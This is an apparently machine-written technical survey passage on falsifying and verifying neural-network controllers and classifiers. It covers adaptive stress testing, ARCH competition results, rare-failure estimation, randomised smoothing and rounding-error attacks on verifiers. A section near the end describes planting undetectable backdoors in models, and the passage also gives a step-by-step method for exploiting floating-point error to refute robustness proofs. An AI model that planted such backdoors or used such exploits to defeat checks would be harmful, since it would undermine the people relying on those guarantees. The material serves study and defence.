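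An analyst could not detect this problem from the success rate alone. By the end, at least one of eight attempts succeeded for every behaviour in all three variants, even though the attacks had become much more alike. An analyst who uses a trained attacker should therefore also measure how varied its attacks are.

Several research groups have encouraged variety by rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones. Training several attackers separately may also produce more varied attacks. In one of Tava's original runs, a single broad strategy accounted for 79 percent of successes at the end of training, while in another, most successes were spread across four strategies. Attackers saved early in training could add further variety, though they succeed less often.

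## Testing a controller over many time steps

When a network steers a vehicle, each output affects the inputs that follow, so proving local robustness at every input is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still fail because small errors compound.

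Suppose a road has edges 5 metres from its centre. The steering network overcorrects, so a vehicle x metres to the right of the centre is 0.9x metres to the left one step later. Small changes to the camera image can shift each new position by at most 1 metre, which the designer considers acceptable. If the vehicle starts at the centre and every shift is to the right, it never gets more than 1 metre from the centre. But if the shifts alternate between right and left, its positions in metres are 1, −1.9, 2.71, −3.44, 4.10, −4.69 and 5.22, and it leaves the road at the seventh step.

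A controller can also be safe without being locally robust. A single shift of 4 metres would violate the designer's limit, but the vehicle would stay on the road and gradually return to the centre.

### Scoring a whole run

Falsification over a trajectory means looking for a sequence of disturbances that makes a run violate a requirement. Corso and colleagues recommend stating the requirement in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, an autonomous car might be required to eventually come within 10 feet of its goal, with a limit of 100 seconds.

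*Temporal-logic robustness* scores how close a run came to violating its requirement. It plays the same role as a classifier's margin, and a negative score means a violation. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. In the road example, the score is the smallest value of 5 − |x| during the run. It is 4 if every shift is to the right, 0.31 after six alternating shifts and −0.22 after seven.

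In another of Corso and colleagues' examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at each moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 20 feet vertically score 100, while aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically score −40.

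Mixing units can make the score a poor guide. Suppose a car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8 seconds whenever its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). A violation occurs if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm and the car reaches 50 in that time. If the engine reaches 3,500 rpm and the car reaches 40, the score is the larger of 500 and 10, so making the car faster doesn't change it. Rescaling the two parts would help, but the analyst may not know their ranges in advance.

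### Searching for a sequence

The simplest approach is to optimise the whole sequence at once. In the road example, the optimiser chooses seven numbers, runs the simulation and receives one score. It needs nothing else from the simulator, but longer runs require more numbers. If each shift is a full metre to the left or right at random, only 2 of the 128 possible seven-step sequences leave the road.

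Path-planning methods build a tree of the states the simulation has reached. Once they find four shifts that bring the vehicle to −3.44, they can return to that state and try both directions without searching for those shifts again. This requires a simulator that can restart from a stored state or replay the earlier steps exactly.

Reinforcement learning searches for a rule, called a policy, for choosing disturbances instead of a particular sequence of them. Here the rule is to push left when the vehicle is on the right and right when it is on the left, which works from any starting position. Many algorithms need no stored states or exact replays, but the policy needs an input. If the simulator's state is hidden, the policy can use the history of its own disturbances, which is enough to alternate them.

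### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure, not just any failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a recent study of ships, Lee and colleagues introduced the method to test a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The analyst supplies a probability p(a) for each disturbance a. The reward at each step is

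- 0 if the run has reached a failure,
- log p(a) if the run continues,
- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without a failure.

If the disturbances are independent, the sum of their log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole sequence. Among runs of the same length that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely. The constants α and β are very large, so any failure gets a higher total reward than any safe run. The distance term gives a safe run a higher reward the closer it comes to a failure, which helps guide the search before it finds one.

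### Steering an aircraft off a taxiway

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied AST to a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Once a second, the controller received a downsampled image of 8 by 16 grey pixels from a camera on the right wing. A network with only 32 ReLUs estimated the aircraft's position and heading and set the rudder.

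Without disturbances, the controller kept the aircraft within about 1 metre of the centre line after 20 seconds in all 400 simulations, which used random starting positions, four kinds of cloud cover and various times of day. The researchers then looked for image disturbances that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre, which they defined as a failure.

At each step, the search selected a single number δ between −δₘₐₓ and δₘₐₓ, because searching directly over all 128 pixels would have been impractical. The size of δ limited how much each pixel could change, and its sign set the direction in which to push the rudder. The verifier Marabou then found the disturbance within that limit that pushed the rudder furthest in that direction.

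Marabou answers yes-or-no queries, so it takes several to find the largest change in the rudder command that an allowed disturbance can cause. Each query checks whether any allowed disturbance can change the command by at least a given amount. The researchers ran ten queries in parallel with evenly spaced amounts, so each round divided the remaining range by 11. They stopped when the range was no wider than 0.003. For example, a range of 0.33 would shrink to 0.03 after one round and 0.0027 after two.

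The researchers used either MCTS or *deep Q-learning* to choose the sequence of δ values. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action in each state. With two actions, the search could choose only the strongest push in either direction. In this setting, MCTS found no failure at a pixel limit of 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, but found a 26-step failure at 0.028.

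At a limit of 0.040, pushing left at every step took the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 0.035, pushing left every time was not enough, but MCTS found that pushing right first and then left worked in 21 steps, much as alternating shifts did in the road example. The table compares the two search methods at this limit. Totals closer to zero are better.

| Actions available | MCTS: steps to failure | MCTS: total log-likelihood | Q-learning: steps to failure | Q-learning: total log-likelihood |
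|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | −147.9 | 28 | −197.2 |
| 4 | 35 | −213.9 | 39 | −252.9 |
| 6 | 46 | −249.5 | 27 | −166.7 |

MCTS did better with two or four actions, and Q-learning did better with six. MCTS runs took 1 to 6 hours, compared with 24 to 36 hours for Q-learning, but Q-learning produced a policy that works from many starting positions. Neither method necessarily found the most likely failure. For example, six-action MCTS returned a much worse failure than the 21-step one, which was still available because the six actions include the two strongest pushes.

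The log-likelihoods are also a questionable way to compare failures of different lengths. The published totals fit a reward of −0.92 − 5,000δ² per step, so even a step without a disturbance lowers the total by 0.92. The 11-step failure at 0.040 therefore scores −98, better than the −126 of the 26-step failure at 0.028, despite its larger disturbances. Here δ is measured in units of its standard deviation, 0.01. Measuring it on the pixel scale would add log 100, about 4.6, to every step, which would change the scores to −47 and −6 and reverse their order.

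The failures did reveal that the policy was vulnerable when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. In these failures, the disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway. When Julian and colleagues replayed the policy from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway if it did not.

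### What the verifier added

To test whether the verifier mattered, Julian and colleagues instead tried 5,000 random disturbances at each step and used the one that changed the rudder most. This took about as long as running Marabou. At a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centre.

Random guessing is as weak here as it is against image classifiers. If all 128 pixels had equally large effects on the rudder and the random changes were uniformly distributed, the strongest of 5,000 random disturbances would move the rudder only about a fifth as far as the strongest possible one. Marabou used the network's weights to find disturbances that moved the rudder a long way, while MCTS or Q-learning treated the simulator as a black box. This combination let the researchers use a photorealistic flight simulator without writing equations for it.

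Julian and colleagues compared Marabou only with random sampling, so their experiment does not show that the method needs a verifier. A gradient attack might have found pushes almost as strong in much less time. Even a query attack like DeepSearch, which tests the effect of each pixel in turn, would need only a few hundred queries per step if the network is nearly linear over such small changes. The evidence also comes from one small network and one simulator.

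Another weakness is that the probability model depends only on the largest pixel change, so it gives a carefully chosen pattern the same probability as random noise of the same size. But using the best of 5,000 random patterns at each step did not cause a failure, so the sequences that AST found are unlikely to result from ordinary camera noise. They are more informative about which patterns the controller is sensitive to.

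### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed the same taxiing task with white-box methods in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two further numbers that captured other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash was visible. They then connected this network's output to the controller's input, producing a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

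The proof has three stages:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and use bound propagation with branch and bound to find the range of steering commands in each.
2. Use equations for the aircraft's motion to list every cell that it could reach one step later.
3. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, then repeatedly mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one.

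Any cell still unmarked at the end is safe. The proof covered aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive mainly when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

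The same reasoning applies to the road example. If each shift is at most 0.5 metres, a vehicle within 5 metres of the centre is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 metres away after the next step. It therefore never leaves the road.

This proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it is consistent with the failures that Julian and colleagues found. The generator learned from 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the proof does not account for pixel noise. Katz and colleagues also restricted the two extra inputs, which can range from −1 to 1, to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the full range. The equations of motion are also simple, with a constant speed and no wind.

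To check the generator, the researchers measured the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. For reference, changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. Small distances are encouraging, but they don't extend the proof to the real images. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.035 gives a distance of only about 0.4, and a sequence of such changes steered the aircraft off the taxiway in the AST study.

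### Verification in the ARCH competition

ARCH is a yearly competition for tools that analyse systems changing continuously over time. One category covers verifying neural-network controllers. The tools compute a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how a verifier can bound the controller and its surroundings together for one step, then use the result as the starting set for the next. Any looseness in one step enlarges the next starting set, so the bounds tend to loosen over time.

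In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The controllers were small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove some of the requirements.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
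| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but training one of them on sets of inputs instead of single points made it far easier to verify. Certified training has the same effect on image classifiers. Docking remains unsolved even though its controller has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The speed limit depends on the distance between the two spacecraft, which makes the requirement non-linear. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for half the original range of starting velocities.

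The verdicts also depend on how a tool models the controller's environment. In one problem, a network advises a pilot on avoiding another aircraft. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe from an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a failure if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

In another problem, a network controls a pendulum. Three tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the requirement was met. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

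Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez and Althoff, 2025) described that year's results as comparable to the previous year's, and Sasaki and colleagues reported essentially the same set of solved problems in 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Falsification in the ARCH competition

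ARCH's falsification category had eight tools in 2026, including two new ones. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro prompts the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs and feeds the resulting scores back to it. ForeSee avoids the problem of mixed units by using MCTS to choose which part of the requirement to score. Ψ-TaLiRo uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores to choose the next input.

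*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ten attempts at each requirement. For three requirements for a car with an automatic transmission, the table shows the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took.

| Requirement | Random | Ψ-TaLiRo | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
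| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| At least 2.5 seconds in third gear after each change into it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) |

Reinforcement learning helped most when failures were hard to find. CRLFal succeeded in every attempt on the first two requirements, even though its team gave it only 100 simulations per attempt instead of the general limit of 1,500. On the third requirement, random inputs found a violation almost immediately, while CRLFal took longer. These searches need far fewer runs than the 5 million queries used to train Domico and colleagues' image attackers, partly because each search has to find only one failure in one system.

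GLLMPro needed only one simulation for the first requirement, probably because it used general knowledge about cars. Its prompts included the input names "throttle" and "brake", and full throttle without braking is an obvious way to exceed a speed limit. On a similar requirement for fourth gear, it needed an average of 161 simulations, while random inputs needed 48.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. The teams ran their own experiments, and some tuned their tools for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same car, and its results date from 2025. No tool found a violation in one of the test systems, a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network.

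### Using cheaper simulators

A realistic simulation can take tens of seconds, so several methods do most of the search in a faster, less accurate simulator. *Multi-fidelity* methods combine simulators with different levels of accuracy. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) trains an attacker that moves between them in both directions. The attacker switches to the accurate simulator once it has explored enough in the fast one, and returns to the fast one when it reaches unfamiliar situations. After the attacker has settled on one failure, the method lowers the reward for a key step on the path to that failure, which encourages the attacker to find others. Beard and Baheri tested the method only on a 4-by-4 grid, where the fast simulator did not accurately model the effects of puddles.

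*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses low-fidelity simulator runs, which need little compute, to correct for chance in a small number of accurate runs. Suppose ten accurate runs have an average reward of 6, and matching runs in the low-fidelity simulator average 5. If thousands of other low-fidelity runs average 4, the ten cases were probably unusually favourable, so the simplest correction lowers the estimate from 6 to 5. The method applies such corrections to the gradients that train a policy. The correction is zero on average, so errors in the low-fidelity simulator do not bias the result. The paper addresses reinforcement learning in general, and its results do not show how much the method would help an attacker find failures.

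The newest work on driving simulators uses search instead of reinforcement learning. *SimFusion* (2026) trains a classifier to predict when a fast simulator will agree with an accurate one, and runs the accurate one when they are likely to differ. Across four simulators, it found more failures than methods that used only one level of simulator accuracy. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces most simulator runs with a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, and runs the real simulator only on the cases that look most likely to fail. Those runs remove false alarms but miss any failure that the network wrongly predicted to be safe.

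## Estimating how often the network fails

Sometimes the attacks find no counterexample and the verifier runs out of time before finding a proof. The analyst can still estimate how often the network would fail on random inputs from an assumed distribution.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the network fails on a share r of inputs. The probability that N independent random inputs produce no failure is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives

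r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 samples without a failure, the analyst can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. For 99.9 percent confidence, the limit is 6.9/N.

This limit holds for a network of any size or design. It requires independent samples from the assumed distribution, so inputs tried during an attack don't count.

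The limit is little guide to how the network fares against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random. In the running example with c = 1.9999, failures fill only about 1/40,000 of the square, along its right edge. A test with 10,000 random inputs finds no failures 78 percent of the time, and the resulting limit of 3 in 10,000 is correct. But PGD reaches the right edge within a few steps from most starting points.

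The difference is much larger for images. In the earlier example of an image with 3,072 values, the most damaging allowed change moves the margin about 96 times as far as a typical random one. If the starting margin is ten times as large as the movement from a typical random change, fewer than one random change in 10²³ causes a failure, but an adversary needs only about a tenth of the allowed change to cause one.

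### Importance sampling

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the sample contains. An error of about 10 percent requires roughly 100 failures, which takes 4 million samples if the rate is 1 in 40,000. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that produces more failures, and then corrects for the change:

r̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the assumed distribution and q is the one the analyst samples from.

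In the example with c = 1.9999, every failure has x₁ of at least 0.9999. If the analyst samples only from this strip, which covers 1/20,000 of the square, each failure has a weight of 1/20,000. About half the samples fail. If 500 out of 1,000 fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.5/20,000, or 1 in 40,000, with an error of about 3 percent.

The difficulty is choosing q. Here the formula for the margin showed where the failures were. If the network also failed along the left edge, sampling only the right strip would miss those failures, and the results would not reveal the mistake.

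### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951, finds the rare region gradually. It uses a series of falling margins L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at zero, and writes the failure rate as a product:

P(m ≤ 0) = P(m ≤ L₁) · P(m ≤ L₂ given m ≤ L₁) · … · P(m ≤ 0 given m ≤ Lₖ₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. If the assumed distribution is uniform, the procedure is as follows:

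1. Draw N random inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs are at or below it, or set it to zero if at least a tenth already fail.
3. Record the share at or below the level and discard the other inputs.
4. Copy the survivors until there are N inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed region or rises above the level.
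5. Return to step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

With c = 1.9999, the levels are about 0.37, 0.04, 0.004, 0.0003 and 0. A tenth of the inputs that reach each of the first four levels pass it, and a quarter of those that pass the fourth are failures. The estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.25, again 1 in 40,000.

The random steps also use queries. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps per copy, this example takes about 400,000 queries for an error of at least 20 percent, while plain sampling would need about a million. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because making them ten times rarer adds one level to the splitting but requires ten times as many plain samples. Corso and colleagues describe the method as a way to approximate the best importance-sampling distribution without writing it as a formula, and note that it works better with many inputs.

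### The failure rate as a measure of robustness

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by the failure rate, which they estimated by multilevel splitting. On a robust network the procedure would run forever, because the margin never reaches zero. They therefore stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen minimum and reported a rate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero does not prove that the network never fails, because the random steps may have missed an isolated group of failures.

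They tested multilevel splitting on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties already known to be true or false. It found a counterexample for all 172 false properties and estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 true ones. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no failures for eight of the false properties. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

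A failure rate can also show changes in robustness that a pass-or-fail verdict would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during certified training against input changes of up to 0.1. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to those of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

They acknowledge that the measure may be unsuitable where there is a capable adversary, since the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

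### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can provide a guarantee against an adversary if the analyst is willing to change the classifier. *Randomised smoothing* replaces the network with a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the class that the network most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify its answer at an input x in four steps:

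1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of x, and take the network's most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

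A share p of a Gaussian distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With 99.9 percent confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within Euclidean distance R of x.

If an adversary shifts x by a distance d, the noisy copies shift with it, and some may move into regions where the network gives another class. In the worst case, the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the original class keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so label access is enough.

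At the centre of the running example, with c = 1.5 and σ = 0.25, the nearest counterexample is 0.75 away, or three standard deviations. The network therefore classifies about 99,865 of the 100,000 noisy copies correctly, which gives a lower limit p of about 0.9983. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9983) is about 2.92, the certified radius is 2.92 × 0.25 = 0.73, close to the actual distance of 0.75.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose the network also failed inside a circle of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 from the reference input. Only about 0.07 percent of the noisy copies would land there, so the certified radius would shrink only to about 0.70. At the circle's centre, which is within that radius, the original network would fail but the smoothed classifier would answer correctly, because most noisy copies of that input land outside the circle.

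In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported the following percentages of ImageNet images, using the best noise level for each radius. No other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

| Euclidean radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows a large change to a few pixels but only a tiny change to every pixel. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph change equally, each can change by only about a third of one step on a 0–255 scale.

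Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Faster hardware reduces the time but not the number of queries. Each prediction by the smoothed classifier also requires querying the network on multiple noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. The underlying network also has to be trained on noisy images, or it will often misclassify the copies.

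### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods use a random sample to construct a set likely to contain the network's output for a new input. The simplest version draws m calibration inputs from a chosen distribution, gives each a score and uses one of the highest scores as an upper limit for new inputs. If the score is minus the margin, this gives a lower limit on the margin that most random inputs satisfy.

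The guarantee involves two probabilities, coverage and confidence, and neither is the probability that the network is robust. *Coverage* is the share of inputs from the chosen distribution that satisfy the limit. *Confidence* is the probability, over the random choice of calibration inputs, that coverage is at least as high as stated.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,000 calibration inputs and sets its limit at the second-highest score. The limit covers less than 99.9 percent of inputs only if at most one calibration input is among the worst 0.1 percent. On average, eight of the 8,000 would be, and the probability of one or none is about 0.3 percent. The limit therefore covers at least 99.9 percent of inputs with about 99.7 percent confidence.

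In the running example with c = 1.9999, the second-lowest of 8,000 margins is positive about 98 percent of the time. In those cases, an analyst who used it as the limit would report that the property holds. The statement about 99.9 percent of inputs would be true, even though the network has counterexamples.

The verifier NNV, which also offers exact analysis with star sets, now has a conformal mode. This mode trains a simpler surrogate network, bounds the surrogate's outputs, and enlarges those bounds by a conformal estimate of the difference between the surrogate and the original network (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026, *NNV3*). If the enlarged set contains no unacceptable output, NNV reports that the property holds. This result is weaker than a proof by bound propagation, because the set may omit the outputs of some allowed inputs.

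Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector. It returned a verdict of "holds" for each property, in 111 to 132 seconds. Each verdict used 9,230 calibration inputs and had 99.9 percent coverage with 99.9 percent confidence. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV and its successor n2v both offered conformal analysis in the 2026 verification competition.

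These methods can handle very large outputs. Hashemi and colleagues analysed networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Certifying 691,200 pixels separately, each with a 0.1 percent chance of error, would guarantee almost nothing about the whole image, so their method bounds all the outputs together. It replaces the surrogate network with a step that moves each output to the nearest point in a shape built from sampled outputs. Each analysis of 720-by-960-pixel street scenes took 18.3 minutes on average.

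Sampling can also tighten bound propagation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates the range of each hidden unit from random inputs and uses those ranges to set CROWN's linear bounds. The sampled ranges are narrower than the proved ones, which allowed certified limits up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. However, a sampled range may miss extreme values, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

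### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Access to a network's internals can help estimate failure rates that are too low for plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random text from eight distributions and estimated how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

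Two of the methods use importance sampling. They compute gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, then choose those tokens more often. The other two extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. The better of these, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

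Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. In the running example, the inputs to the two hidden units, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, are uncorrelated over the square, but they cannot both be near 2. With c = 2.5, treating them as independent gives an estimated failure rate of about 1.3 percent, although the network never fails.

Importance sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. All four methods beat plain sampling, although the simpler extrapolation method barely did. Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the function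 as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how Wu and Hilton's earlier study compared the methods. The study's scoring could not handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an analyst would not have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

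Parulekar and Liu instead apply multilevel splitting to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. An analyst worried about missing a dangerous output might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition.

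Both activation methods can estimate a failure rate without finding a failure, but they depend on a simplified model of the activations. Some of the activations they consider may not correspond to any real input. The evidence for both methods comes from very small models and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe related work on full responses by Angell and colleagues (2026). Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them.

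### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Testing cannot rule out a deliberately hidden weakness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can add a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that only someone with a secret key can exploit. Their proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can create. If the signatures are secure, no efficient method that only queries the original and altered networks can find an input on which they differ. This limit applies to random sampling, query attacks and trained agents.

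White-box access does not always help. For certain training methods that use random features, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. As a result, an efficient, sound verifier must usually fail to prove robustness for both the clean and the backdoored networks. If it succeeded on the clean ones, its failure on the backdoored ones would reveal the backdoor.

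These results concern weaknesses that someone plants on purpose, and do not imply that accidental ones are equally hard to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes backdoors planted through corrupted training data from cryptographic ones. It may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied in 2025. Randomised smoothing offers some protection against undetected backdoors. Its theorem holds for any network, so a backdoor cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer within a correctly certified radius.

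## Checking that a verdict is right

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, no matter how the falsifier found it. A claim of robustness has no such test, so it is only as reliable as the verifier's theory and code, including any solver or library that the verifier calls.

The annual verification competition therefore requires a tool that reports a violation to submit a counterexample. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample, and a valid one refutes the other tool's proof. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

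### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. Suppose c = 2.0000001 in the running example. The smallest margin is 0.0000001, so the network is robust and a verifier can prove it. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2 are about 0.00000024 apart, so a 32-bit version of the network stores c as exactly 2. Its margin at (1, 0) is then zero, which is a violation.

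The order of operations also affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order between runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and took 32 images from each set that MIPVerify had proved robust. Their attack has three steps:

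1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness, so that the smallest margin is barely above zero.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an allowed input with a margin close to that minimum.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that input, keeping those that lower the margin as the deployed software computes it.

Researchers tested five ways of computing a convolutional layer in the PyTorch library, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an allowed input that the software misclassified, although the verifier MIPVerify had ruled out any such input. Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

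These images were unusually fragile because the attack deliberately darkened them. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it succeeds only when the true margin is well above zero, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a wrong verdict. One class has a constant score of 0.0000001, and the other class's score comes from a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off, but rounding errors switched it on in all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by 10 million brings them to an ordinary size. Requiring a slightly larger margin or ε therefore protects against some accidental errors but not against a malicious designer.

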